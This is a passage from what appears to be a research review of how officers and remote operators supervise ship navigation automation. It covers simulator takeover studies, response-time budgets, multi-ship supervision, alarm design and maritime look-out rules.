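An even bigger gap in accident files is the accidents that were averted. Suppose navigation equipment makes 1,000 dangerous errors and officers catch 990 of them in time. If the other ten all lead to accidents, investigators will find ten officers who failed to catch an error. If officers catch only half, investigators will find 500 such officers. In both cases, every file will describe someone who monitored badly, so reading the files cannot show what share of errors officers catch. The files also cannot show how often alarms work, because an alarm that stops an officer from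 running aground seldom leads to an investigation. The sleeping officer whom CHIRP described would have appeared in accident files only if the ship had hit something.

Accident investigation files give better evidence of how a failure can happen than of how often it does. They show, for instance, that a false position can go unnoticed through more than a day of hourly checks, and that officers can miss a ship plainly visible on radar. They also contain some evidence for the value of people watching the sea. The *Royal Majesty*'s look-outs saw the lights and the discoloured water, and a crew member on deck was the first to raise the alarm on the *Scot Explorer*. These people noticed what the officer in charge had missed, but their warnings either came too late or had no effect.

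Supporters of automation cite the same collisions as its critics. An April 2026 Marine Link article featuring the software maker Robosys began with Moll's examples and argued for "digital watchkeepers". The argument has some force. The *Happy Falcon* and the *Stena Immaculate* were both stationary and visible on radar for over 20 minutes. Software that tracked every echo, whether or not an officer had selected it, would probably have detected them, and software that also controlled the rudder might have turned the approaching ships in time. On the *Scot Carrier*, such software could have blocked the planned turn towards the barge.

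But these are guesses about equipment that was not on board, and they assume the crew would have left it on. Officers who silenced their ECDIS because it sounded too often might also switch off software that kept altering course for harmless traffic. The risk was different on the *Royal Majesty*, where the autopilot worked as designed but followed a false position onto a shoal. Collision-avoidance software might not have prevented that grounding, since no other ship was involved. A system that compared the GPS position with Loran-C, or with the radar picture of Nantucket, could have caught the error without relying on the second officer to doubt the GPS.

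## How well do navigators take over in simulators and control rooms?

Accident files leave out the errors that officers caught in time. In a simulator, researchers choose when something fails, so they can count the people who notice as well as those who don't. Researchers have run few such experiments on ship navigation, and those were small.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) sorts the situations a remote operator may face by who detects the problem. If the system detects it, the operator may approve the system's solution, reject it, or have to manage without one. If only the operator notices, they must take over without the system's help, which is a harder test for someone who has been monitoring automation.

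### A compass that drifts

Researchers tested takeovers on a conventional bridge with 14 qualified officers and 14 cadets in the last phase of their training. Each stood watch alone in a simulator, in daylight and light traffic, while an autopilot steered a bulk carrier due north at 14 knots. They also had to complete a logbook, a worksheet and quizzes, to imitate the paperwork on a real watch.

After the ship passed an oncoming vessel, the gyrocompass that guided the autopilot began to drift. The ship slowly turned, but the display still showed a heading of 000. Other clues to the turn were the clicking of the magnetic compass, the clouds moving across the window and the shifting positions of nearby ships. An alarm sounded after 414 seconds, when the ship was 20 degrees off course. The exercise ended about four minutes later.

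Seven participants reacted before the alarm, the fastest after 213 seconds, five reacted after it, and the other 16 never reacted. If the compass drifted at a steady rate, the ship was about 0.3 nautical miles off its track when the alarm sounded and 0.7 nautical miles off at the end. Such an error is harmless in open water but could run a ship aground in a channel.

Of those who completed more than half of the paperwork, only one noticed the fault, and only after the alarm. This fits the 1993 finding by Parasuraman and colleagues that people miss failures when other work competes for their attention. However, participants chose how much paperwork to do, and those who never noticed the fault had more time to do it.

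Every participant also did another exercise, in which fire alarms sounded every 90 seconds. Nine of those who did the fire-alarm exercise first noticed the drifting compass, compared with three of those who did it second. The researchers suggest that the alarms had made the first group more alert, though that group may simply have become used to the simulator.

This result doesn't show that 57% of officers at sea would miss such a fault. The participants had only 11 minutes to find it, and they may have thought that finishing the paperwork mattered because the people running the exercise had given it to them. But *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019) describes a smaller experiment with a similar result. It had 12 participants, and all but one of those without special training missed a failure that triggered no alarm.

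### Judging the software's plan

If a system alerts the officer before a difficult situation, the officer does not have to watch constantly but, once alerted, must quickly judge whether the software's plan is safe. Researchers tested this with seven deck officers in a Norwegian bridge simulator. Each went through eight scenarios based on real traffic at a ferry crossing in Storfjorden, a fjord in north-western Norway.

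The system called the officer to the bridge of an 80-metre container ship, where a chart showed the original route and the proposed detour. One to two minutes later, it began the manoeuvre unless the officer intervened. Three independent experts had assessed the system's eight plans, four of which needed an intervention.

The officers did well in simple traffic but worse in complicated situations. In one scenario, all seven correctly intervened. In another, five intervened when they should have left the system alone. Two of those five brought the ship dangerously close to another vessel and told interviewers afterwards that they had not realised it.

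The officers also differed greatly in how readily they intervened. One intervened in seven of the eight scenarios, stopping all four bad plans but also overriding three of the four good ones. Another intervened only twice, and so let at least two bad plans go ahead. Officers who felt they understood the system's reasoning were no more accurate than the rest.

Half of the plans in this experiment were bad, a rate no shipowner would accept in service. If only one plan in 100 were bad, and an officer overrode three-quarters of the bad plans and a quarter of the good ones, then out of 400 plans the officer would stop three of the four bad ones and override 99 good ones. Even if every bad plan would have led to an accident, the officer would cause more accidents than they prevented if more than about 3% of the needless overrides led to one. A supervisor of very reliable software therefore has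 to be good at recognizing when not to intervene.

Several officers who intervened needlessly said they had only wanted to carry out the manoeuvre sooner. A button for approving the plan early might have solved this. The experiment also left out the hours before the call, so the officers had neither sat through a dull watch nor been woken up. Research on whether explanations would help is at an early stage. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), four experienced mariners monitored a simulated system that explained its choices, but the study was designed to collect their opinions, and the software was given the exact positions of the other vessels.

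### Boredom without much loss of performance

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested both ways of gaining control. Their 32 participants, some of them navigators and the others video-game players, supervised simulated vessels from the shore. According to the description of Veitch's published dataset (2023), these were autonomous ferries. Each participant first dealt with a handover and then with a takeover. The researchers varied five things:

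| What varied | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigator or gamer | Neither group excelled |
| Monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with minor effects on performance |
| Vessels supervised | One or three | Worse with three |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 |
| Decision support | Available or not | Worse without it |

Half an hour of monitoring affected boredom but hardly affected performance, perhaps because bored people respond only slightly later, which matters only if they have no time to spare. A five-second delay, for example, would use up a quarter of a 20-second window but only a twelfth of a 60-second one. In an earlier version of the paper, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) reported that monitoring time influenced performance in combination with time pressure.

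The automation also signalled the handover, which may have restored the participants' attention much as a telephone call did in Mackworth's experiment. In any case, half an hour is short, and they knew they were in an experiment where something was likely to happen.

People can also be distracted for much of a session and still respond well. In a four-hour laboratory experiment with simulated unmanned vehicles that needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, participants were distracted almost half the time. They became less able to keep their attention on the task, but generally got faster at reacting to events the system announced. This is encouraging for handovers, but is little evidence of how people respond to events the system does not announce.

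The experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate effect of boredom. Five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations, with one participant for each. Comparing 16 people with another 16 gives less than a 30% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The conclusion about gamers also changed somewhat between versions, as the earlier one reported that they had an advantage in some conditions.

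The experiment is also a poor guide to whether takeovers are harder than handovers, because all participants did the handover first. By the takeover, they had practised and had reason to expect trouble. The time limits suit a ferry near a quay or a small boat better than a ship at sea. At 10 knots, a vessel travels about 100 metres in 20 seconds.

Researchers have also begun to test handovers to the shore on real vessels. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a live trial in a harbour basin in which five people overrode a small autonomous vessel. The researchers selected the participants internally and had them think aloud while using the interface, so the trial does not measure how quickly navigators would take over under pressure.

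Emergencies involve more than steering. Fabricius, Sjöblom and Nilsson staged a person overboard, a fire, an evacuation and a lost connection on an uncrewed river ferry, with professional rescuers and a simulated remote operator. They observed problems with communication, coordination and awareness of the situation. However well an operator ashore steers the ferry, there may be nobody on board to help a passenger.

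### How long does a master need?

Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), looked for evidence in what already happens on ships when an officer of the watch calls the master. The master has to get to the bridge, work out what is going on and perhaps take control. An officer on call for an unattended bridge would have to do much the same.

In a survey of 47 qualified masters, 38 had been called to the bridge in an emergency, about 11 times each on average. The masters estimated they needed 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimates were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call. More experienced masters did not report shorter times.

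They also reported that in their most recent emergency they had needed 3.2 minutes on average and had 10.3 available. In their most stressful one, they had needed 3.1 minutes and had 8.1. Collision avoidance was the most common type of stressful call, which the researchers take as a sign that officers may call too late.

These times are probably optimistic for an unattended bridge. The masters were recalling their own performance, and those whose response ended in disaster may be less likely to answer a survey about it. They also took over from an officer who had been watching the situation and could explain it. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters rated the officer's handover as effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms and messages. On an unattended bridge, the master would have to rely on the alarms and messages alone to understand what had happened.

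### Working out a time budget

Suppose two ships are heading straight for each other at 13 knots each, so they are closing at 26 knots. If they are D nautical miles apart, they will collide in 60D/26 minutes, which is 13.8 minutes from six miles and 2.3 minutes from one mile.

The supervisor cannot use all of this time, because the ship must turn early enough to pass clear. When two ships meet head-on at equal speeds and one turns by an angle θ, they pass D × sin(θ/2) apart, where D is the distance between them when the turn is complete. A turn of 60 degrees completed at one mile gives a passing distance of half a mile. Larger ships respond more slowly than the *Scot Carrier* did, so this estimate allows two minutes for the turn.

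If the alarm sounds at six miles, the supervisor has 13.8 − 2.3 − 2 = 9.5 minutes to notice it, reach the controls and understand the situation. The table shows how much time is left after subtracting plausible times for different supervisors.

| Supervisor | Time to notice (min) | Time to reach the controls and understand (min) | Time to spare (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer on the bridge, alarm works | 0.5 | 2 | 7 |
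| Officer on the bridge, no alarm, average delay | 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Officer on the bridge, no alarm, longest delay | 12 | 2 | −4.5 |
| Officer on call, average time from the survey | 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Officer on call, longest emergency time from the survey | 0.5 | 10 | −1 |
| Officer on call who takes 15 minutes to reach the bridge | 0.5 | 17 | −8 |
| Remote operator, free to respond | 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
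| Remote operator, busy with another ship for 10 minutes | 10 | 3.5 | −4 |

In the rows without an alarm, the officer is assumed to check the traffic every 12 minutes. The 15 minutes to reach the bridge is the limit in ABB's proposal, and the times for understanding the situation on the bridge and ashore are assumptions.

An officer on call who responds as quickly as the average master has time to spare. An officer on the bridge who looks up at the wrong moment may be too late, so being there is an advantage only if the officer is watching or an alarm works. But the officer on call depends entirely on early detection. If the system first detects the other vessel at three miles, the time available falls to 2.6 minutes. That leaves the officer on the bridge a few seconds to spare, while the average officer on call is almost a minute late.

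At one mile, the turn would take nearly all of the 2.3 minutes. No supervisor could achieve a half-mile passing distance from there, and one who needed three minutes to respond would act only after the collision.

To give an officer the full hour that ABB proposes, the system would have to raise the alarm when the ships were about 28 nautical miles apart. That may be realistic for a tanker on radar, but not for a small fishing boat.

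The supervisor would have more time if the other ship also turned, as the collision regulations require when two power-driven ships meet head-on, or if the supervisor's own ship slowed down. There would be less time in a narrow channel or among several ships, where a 60-degree turn could create a new danger. Someone woken from deep sleep could still be groggy when the time ran out.

### How many ships can one person supervise?

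MUNIN, a European project on uncrewed cargo ships, proposed that each operator ashore should monitor six ships. Each ship's dashboard had nine coloured flags, so the operator had 54 to track. A yellow flag meant that something needed attention but was not critical, and a red flag meant that the operator needed to act.

In *From desk to field*, Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015) tested a prototype over two days with four master mariners and an engineer. The participants took turns as operator, captain and engineer in five scenarios, including two engine faults, heavy weather and a ship that failed to give way. One operator missed an alarm while busy with several tasks. Some alarms came late or not at all, and a participant complained that they "didn't give us a proper time to react".

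The operator in the collision scenario hoped to solve the problem alone and admitted calling the captain late. The captain then had to make the final decision while knowing the least about the situation. Operators also lacked the physical cues they would have had on board, such as the feel of the waves and the sound of the engines.

Software faults caused some of these difficulties, and the participants had only about two hours of preparation. Nobody tried the same scenarios with fewer ships, so it is unclear from the trials whether six was too many. The trials do show that a captain ashore is a weak safeguard if the operator delays calling the captain.

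Arholm, whose thesis drew on work at MARIN, points out that MUNIN's report did not explain how the project arrived at six ships and marked the results as inconclusive. The operator was supposed to actively check each ship in turn for five minutes, then passively watch all six for 30 minutes, so each ship would go 55 minutes between close checks. If a fault began at a random moment and only a close check could reveal it, it would go unnoticed for about 25 minutes on average. A ship at 15 knots travels more than six miles in that time.

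Arholm directly compared supervising one, three and six ships. Thirteen people with some navigation experience took part in four half-hour sessions, three of which included an incident, such as a rudder failure or a vessel suddenly appearing on the chart. The system had no audible alarms, so the participants had to notice trouble on the screens.

| Average result | One ship | Three ships | Six ships |
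|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (lower is easier) | 1.80 | 2.58 | 2.66 |
| Awareness rating (lower is better) | 1.82 | 2.55 | 2.61 |
| Reaction time | 37 s | 25 s | 52 s |

People supervising six ships reported significantly more workload and less awareness of the situation than people supervising one. Reaction times and passing distances did not differ significantly, but each group had only four or five people, so only a very large difference would have been clear. In one scenario, the average passing distance was about 200 metres with one ship and under 40 with six. Participants who felt more aware believed they had performed better, but they did not keep their ships significantly farther from danger. Operators' own reports are therefore a poor basis for deciding how many ships they can handle.

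In most of the other experiments, extra ships also added work. *Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships* (Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues, 2023) found higher workload with three ships than with one. Veitch and colleagues found worse performance as well. These results are reasonable evidence that supervising three ships is harder than supervising one, but they do not establish a safe maximum.

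In *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS*, Murai (2026) used sensors to track a captain's gaze and heart while the captain watched recordings from four ships. The captain's gaze depended on how congested the waters were, and mental workload stayed stable. The study tested only this one very experienced captain, who had no ship to steer. In a simulator study of people monitoring one or several ships, *遠隔操船における複数隻監視の基礎的研究* (a basic study of monitoring several ships remotely), 前畑, 鈴木 and colleagues (2026) found that safety depended on whether people reconsidered their first decision as the traffic changed. An operator who makes a sound decision about one ship and then turns to another may not notice when the first decision stops being sound.

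The number of ships an operator supervises matters most when two of them need help at once. Suppose each ship needs the operator for half an hour a day, at a random time. With n ships, one call will begin during another n(n − 1)/48 times a day on average. That is once every eight days with three ships and five times as often with six, although the number of calls only doubles. With ten ships, which *Situation Awareness in Remote Operation of Autonomous Ships* mentions as an aim, it would happen nearly twice a day.

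In practice the calls would tend to cluster, because ships in the same area meet the same storm or crowded strait. The operator may also be under more strain at such times. In the nine experiments behind *EEG Based Workload and Stress Assessment During Remote Ship Operations*, operators' stress levels changed significantly when their workload increased and when their ships were in harsh weather. A second crew can take over some of the ships, as the Norwegian design proposes, but it must then work out what is happening on ships it has not been watching.

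In real operations, one person has supervised as many as three ships, though not yet their navigation. The Norwegian company Massterly got approval to supervise one vessel from shore in July 2025 and expanded to two in October. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, it began a three-vessel trial in February 2026 with the *Yara Birkeland*, *Marit* and *Therese*, all of which still had bridge crews on board.

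SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* describes a project in which a person ashore replaces the chief engineer. It explains that moving the navigator ashore, and then the captain, still requires approval. The project should produce useful evidence on how people divide their attention between ships, but an engineer watching three engine rooms does not have to track the traffic around each ship.

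### Half an hour in a simulator, a month at sea

Participants in these experiments typically met a failure within half an hour, while an officer at sea may go months without one. Suppose a system averages one dangerous error per 1,000 hours. An officer who supervises it for eight hours a day on a 30-day voyage has about a 21% chance of meeting an error. Participants who expect trouble within minutes are therefore poor substitutes for officers who are used to long periods without failures.

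The trials also left out most of what makes an officer tired. No participant had worked six hours on, six hours off for three weeks, or had to wake up before taking control. Li and colleagues kept students at a simulated remote-control station for up to four hours, but to measure their sleepiness rather than how well they took over. Most participants in the trials had used their system for only a few hours. Longer exposure could make people worse at taking over, as they lose practice and come to trust the system, or better, as they learn where it tends to fail.

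Researchers could not realistically reproduce such rare failures in a simulator. At one error per 1,000 hours, they would need to run one simulator day and night for almost three and a half years, or about 30,000 hours, to observe 30 errors. A hundred ships in service, each under way half of the time, would sail 36,000 hours in a month and produce about 36 errors. If their software logged every handover and intervention, researchers could see how long officers took to take over and how often they overrode a good plan. The logs would still miss any error that neither the officer nor the software noticed and that happened to do no harm.

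## Which ways of sharing the work keep the supervisor able to act?

A supervisor can step in usefully only if they understand the situation and still have the time and means to change it. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, reviewed 12 articles and concluded that a supervisor needs the authority and ability to reverse a bad decision as well as a clear display. They picked articles containing the word "oversight" from a November 2022 search, so the review is a better guide to how researchers think about the problem than to which remedies work.

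### Let the officer steer and the machine check

The simplest remedy is to leave the steering to the officer and use software to advise or warn. The officer then has to follow the traffic to do the job. In the experiment by Müller-Plath and colleagues, students were better at predicting what would come next and at saying how many ships were nearby when they steered by hand than when they used autopilot. The records of aircraft and cars also support this approach, since the clearest safety gains came from devices that catch the mistakes of a person in control.

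Advice doesn't help if people ignore it. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which software told students whether to turn a simulated ship left or right to avoid a collision. The advice was right 87% of the time, but the students followed it only 71% of the time. If they rejected good and bad advice equally often, and then turned the other way, they chose the right direction about 66% of the time (0.71 × 0.87 + 0.29 × 0.13), compared with 87% if they had always followed the advice. They were most reluctant to follow advice to turn left, which went against the collision rules they had just learned.

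An officer who steers all night also gets none of the relief that automation is meant to provide. One compromise is for the officer to navigate by hand for part of each watch. That would keep skills fresh and force the officer to study the traffic, but the officer could lose track of who is steering at every switch, as some Tesla drivers did. In the harbour trial in *Foundation models on the bridge*, the five people who took control of a small vessel needed the screen to always show clearly whether they or the software had control.

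### Show what the software sees and intends

If the software does steer, its display can show what it has detected, what it plans to do and why, which researchers call transparency. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret 16 traffic situations on the display of a collision-avoidance system, with four levels of detail. According to Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers chose what to show by observing and interviewing 11 navigators at work, then refined the display with five navigators.

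More detail in the display improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. Complex traffic generally made situations harder to understand, but with the more detailed display it no longer affected how well navigators grasped the meaning of what they saw. However, they took longer to understand the software's decisions and plans when the display included the reasoning behind them. That delay is manageable for an officer with ten minutes to act but may not be for one with 60 seconds. It would make sense to show the plan first and the reasons on request.

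The navigators only had to interpret the display, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have stopped a bad plan. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. Extra layers of information did not improve every aspect of awareness, and participants tended to become passive in their decisions. A persuasive explanation could make an officer more willing to accept a bad plan.

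Evidence on transparency from other fields is positive overall but inconsistent. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, of which nine were military and none maritime. A later meta-analysis that Pharmer and colleagues cite found that transparency made people more accurate but also more dependent on the automation, which is harmless only while the automation is right.

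The content of the software's explanations may matter as much as the amount of detail. Pharmer and colleagues told 72 psychology students in advance that the software took the collision regulations into account. These students followed its advice more often than those in the earlier experiment and passed other ships at safer distances. However, the researchers had also changed the software to favour the regulations, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement. In a second experiment, half the participants also saw the software's confidence in each recommendation, which brought no benefit. An officer about to override a plan may most want to know why the software rejected the obvious alternative. Four mariners tried this kind of explanation in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*.

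### Show what changed

An officer returning to the bridge needs to know what happened while they were away. Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, tested an aid that put an arrow beside any value that had risen or fallen sharply. In the test, 22 students supervised a simulated vessel on dynamic positioning, watching nine values such as wind strength and thruster power. In half of the scenarios they had to leave this task for about two minutes to do another one. An alarm then sounded, and they chose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the vessel.

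| | Correct responses | Time to respond | Effort (0 to 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interrupted, no arrows | 80% | 14.6 s | 50 |
| Not interrupted, arrows | 70% | 14.8 s | 53 |
| Interrupted, no arrows | 58% | 26.4 s | 79 |
| Interrupted, arrows | 78% | 23.9 s | 67 |

After an interruption, the arrows restored the students' accuracy almost completely, but not their speed. The gain of 2.5 seconds is statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which checks for an improvement but not for a slowdown. They suggest that the arrows showed the students what had changed but didn't remind them what they had been doing.

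Van der Kleij and colleagues also concluded that the arrows increased workload for people who had not been away. They based this on effort ratings of 53 against 50 and reported no direct test of the difference. However, some students complained that the arrows were distracting, so it may be best to show them only after an absence.

On a ship, such an aid could mark every vessel that had appeared or altered course since the officer left, but it could miss a slow change. The arrows appeared when a value moved past a threshold within five seconds, but the *Royal Majesty* drifted at about half a knot, or just over a metre in that time. A display that relied on the ship's false GPS position would have shown no drift. The students were also away for only two minutes and could follow written rules for choosing a response, whereas an officer may return after hours of sleep and have to judge the traffic.

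### Alarms that crews leave on

Crews silence alarms mainly because the alarms sound too often, so the obvious remedy is to have fewer of them. Suppose the distances at which other ships pass are evenly spread, and an alarm sounds for every ship due to pass within a set limit. Halving the limit then halves the number of alarms. If only passes closer than a tenth of a mile are dangerous, a one-mile limit gives one real danger in every ten alarms, and a half-mile limit gives one in every five.

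A lower limit might have helped on the *Scot Carrier*, whose AIS registered the barge as dangerous when it was due to pass 0.88 miles away. With a half-mile limit, the alarm would not have sounded then, but it would still have sounded after the ship turned towards the barge. However, a low limit leaves less room for error in the predicted passing distance. Alarm systems could also let an officer silence the alarm for one ship for a while, and sound it again if that ship changed course, so that nobody had to turn off every alarm.

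An alarm should also show how urgent it is. *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) sketches a screen for operators ashore. An orange border means that the operator need not act. The screen shows where the other ship is, which collision rule applies and what the software proposes, and a shrinking pie chart shows the time left before the software acts by itself. The operator can choose another manoeuvre with a click. Porathe presents this as a concept, without test results, and acknowledges that such a screen helps only if the software has interpreted the situation correctly.

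Saghafian and colleagues also conclude from research on cars that alerts should work the same way across manufacturers and that designers should avoid oversensitive systems. Neither change would stop officers from resetting the bridge watch alarm without looking up, though a camera that tracks their gaze might.

### Software that buys time

If nobody responds to an alarm, the software can slow the ship, stop it or steer to a safer position. How much time this gains depends on the danger. Two ships six miles apart, heading straight for each other at 13 knots each, will meet in 13.8 minutes. Ignoring the time it takes to lose speed, they will meet in 20 minutes if one slows to 5 knots and in 27.7 if it stops. Stopping can at most double the time available in this case, because the other ship keeps coming. If the danger is an anchored tanker or a rock, stopping removes the time limit.

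Veitch and colleagues found that giving people 60 seconds instead of 20 helped, but a stationary ship is not always safe. *Foundation models on the bridge* tests whether vision-language models (AI models that interpret images and respond in words) can choose a better option than staying still. The researchers used photographs of 40 harbour scenes containing a fire, a person in the water, a warning sign or a flag showing that divers were below. Other software drew several short, numbered routes over open water on each picture, and the model picked one or chose to hold position. At least 11 people rated the options for each scene.

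The raters accepted the best model's choice in 68% of scenes, compared with 45% for holding position. With only 40 scenes, the size of the model's advantage is uncertain. In simulations of the ten scenes with fires, the vessel was an average of 3.5 metres farther from the fire after a minute at one knot. The models often missed small things, especially diver flags and people in the water, and sometimes gave sensible general advice, such as slowing down, without recognising the danger.

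In the harbour trial, the researchers raised each alert by hand, so they did not test whether the system could detect danger on its own. The model took about 30 seconds to respond, during which a vessel at 10 knots travels about 150 metres. The trial used 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better. Even so, an operator might have to take over in the middle of a mistaken manoeuvre.

An automatic safety response that protects an engine can endanger the whole ship. Porathe gives the example of the cruise ship *Viking Sky*, which lost all power in a storm off Norway in March 2019 with 1,373 people on board. Its generators were low on lubricating oil and shut down, apparently automatically, to prevent damage. The ship drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before engineers restarted the generators. Porathe argues that the crew should have been able to postpone the shutdown,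 since sheltered water was only half an hour away. He wrote before the final accident report, so his account of the cause is provisional, but his general point about automatic shutdowns is sound.

### A control room that feels like a ship

Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) have tried to restore some of the physical cues that people lose when they supervise from shore. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes the workstation they developed over seven rounds of design and testing. They began with a single screen in a van and ended with a 225-degree display, directional sound and controls that give physical feedback, which they tested on a small ferry.

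Ocean Autonomy Cluster, an industry network, reports that the design substantially improved operators' awareness and reduced their mental effort, but gives no figures. The approach seems best suited to controlling one vessel, because an operator watching six could not view six panoramas at once and would still need something like Porathe's alarm screen to decide which ship to attend to. More immersive displays can also divide attention. In the harbour trial, people who had to look back and forth between a map and the camera picture asked for warnings and distances on the picture itself.

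### Practice and failure drills

Officers could keep their skills by regularly navigating without automation. The 747 pilots were much better at flying by hand than at navigating without the computer. An hour of fixing the ship's position by radar and landmarks would therefore probably help officers more than an hour at the wheel.

Simulators can supply failures that are too rare to learn from at sea. If a system makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, an officer who supervises it for eight hours a day, half the year, will see about three errors every two years. A day in a simulator with ten failures would provide nearly seven years' worth. Training may also teach officers not to intervene needlessly. Saghafian and colleagues cite a study of remote ship monitoring in which skilled operators were better at this.

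Drills probably improve how officers respond to a fault more than their chances of noticing it. Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice did not remove complacency, and anyone in a simulator expects something to go wrong. Porathe doubts that remote operators who have lost their ship-handling skills could take full manual control. He suggests that they set a heading and speed, or drag points on the route, and let the automation steer. This requires less skill, but it doesn't help if the steering automation has failed.

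### Shorter turns and lighter loads

Shorter monitoring turns should help, since the accuracy of Mackworth's volunteers fell fastest in the first half hour. Half-hour turns might be practical in a control room where a colleague sits at the next desk. On a ship, a ten-minute handover would take a third of each turn, and two watchkeepers who swapped every half hour would not have long enough breaks to sleep.

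Porathe proposes varying the work instead. An operator's shift would mix port entrances and narrow channels with quiet ocean passages, and each period would have a "readiness level", an estimate of how long the operator might need to respond. The ship's software could then alert the operator earlier when the response was likely to be slow. But the level would come from a timetable, so it would be wrong whenever an operator was drowsy or unexpectedly busy. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* suggests estimating the operator's state as they work and adjusting the display to suit, which would solve this problem only if the estimates were reliable.

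There is better evidence for limiting the number of ships, since most of the simulator experiments found three harder to supervise than one.

### What seafarers say they want

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of seafarers and nautical students. Respondents looked at still images of two traffic situations, first without and then with advice from an AI assistant. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those 66 were captains or watch officers.

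The respondents trusted the assistant cautiously, and about as much in the confusing situation as in the clear one. They thought it could save time and give young officers confidence, but worried about faulty sensors, extra alarms and junior officers who never learn to judge traffic themselves. Most said the advice had not changed their decision, but this is weak evidence of resistance to AI, because the advice was always correct and most had already reached the same answer.

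Attitudes are also a poor guide to behaviour. In both experiments by Pharmer and colleagues, people's trust in the software was only weakly related to how often they followed it. The table therefore ranks the remedies by measured performance and lists opinions separately.

| Remedy | Measured performance | What users say | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person steers, machine checks | Fewer accidents with some warning and protection devices in aircraft and cars; better awareness in one ship simulator | Useful second opinion, but a risk of over-reliance | Strongest, though mostly from outside shipping |
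| Fewer ships per operator | Usually worse performance or more workload with three ships than with one | More ships feel harder | Fairly good, but no safe maximum |
| Showing plans and reasons | Better awareness among 34 navigators, mixed results elsewhere | Navigators like to see what will happen next | Fairly good for understanding, weak for takeovers |
| Highlighting changes | Correct responses up from 58% to 78% after an absence | Distracting when not needed | One small experiment with students |
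| Practice and drills | Some skills faded in pilots; drivers were faster the second time | Fear of losing skills | Indirect |
| Shorter turns | Attention fades within half an hour in the laboratory | Monitoring is boring | Indirect |
| Slowing, stopping or moving clear | Acceptable choices in 68% of 40 scenes | Operators want to see who has control | Early tests |
| Better alarms | Accidents show that crews silence existing ones | Fear of more alarms | Good on the problem, weak on the remedy |
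| Immersive control room | No figures published with the claims | Designers report better awareness | Weakest |

A remedy with little evidence behind it may still work well, since some effects are clear without an experiment. For example, a ship that stops in time will not hit an anchored tanker.

### Keep the officer involved, or relieve the officer fully?

One approach keeps the officer involved by giving them real navigation work throughout the watch. The opposite approach lets the officer rest and relies on a ship that can stay safe until somebody arrives. Porathe favours the second approach to handovers, arguing that automation should never disengage and pass the ship to an unprepared operator. He still wants people to be able to override the automation, which the *Viking Sky*'s crew apparently could not do. A ship can allow this without depending on anyone to intervene within seconds.

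Keeping officers involved works better when the software has not detected its own error and so cannot call for help. The *Royal Majesty*'s look-outs, for example, saw lights and discoloured water that contradicted the GPS. But involved officers still stand watch at 0400, when they are least fit to do it. Full relief gives them a chance to sleep, which is the aim of B ZERO, and doesn't rely on a bored person's attention. But the software must then handle every emergency that develops faster than a person can wake up and respond.

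Suppose the software makes dangerous errors equally often whether the officer stays involved or is relieved. Let h be the share of these errors that an involved officer misses, u the share that the software fails to notice, and f the share of noticed errors after which it fails to keep the ship safe until help comes. Relieving the officer is at least as safe as keeping the officer involved if u + (1 − u)f ≤ h. The disagreement is about the sizes of these three shares.

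If an alert officer misses one error in ten, u and f can each be at most about 5%, which is a demanding standard. If a drowsy officer misses half, they can each be as high as 29%. People who disagree about the two designs may therefore agree about the software and disagree only about how well an officer keeps watch in the small hours. The comparison leaves out the mistakes that officers introduce themselves and the benefit of sleep to later watches, both of which favour relief.

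The best way to share the work probably depends on the waters. In mid-ocean, the software has few ships to deal with and plenty of room to stop, and the officer has little real work to stay involved in. In a crowded strait, stopping may be dangerous, and the officer has enough to do. Neither approach supports leaving an officer with nothing to do when they may have to take over from the software at a minute's notice, and supervising a system like HiNAS Control can come close to that on a quiet night. Saghafian and colleagues ask whether every system needs to be highly automated. For a small coastal ship that is rarely out of traffic, a good collision warning and a third watchkeeper might help more than software that steers.

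## What do the rules require of the person supervising?

STCW and the collision regulations limit owners' choice between keeping officers involved and letting them rest. Since 1991, governments at the IMO have argued about a smaller step, letting the officer of the watch keep the night look-out alone.

### The night look-out trials

STCW requires a separate look-out at night. According to an older version of the text reproduced by the US National Maritime Center, the person at the wheel does not count as the look-out, except on small ships with a clear view all round. By day, the officer of the watch may be the only look-out under certain conditions.

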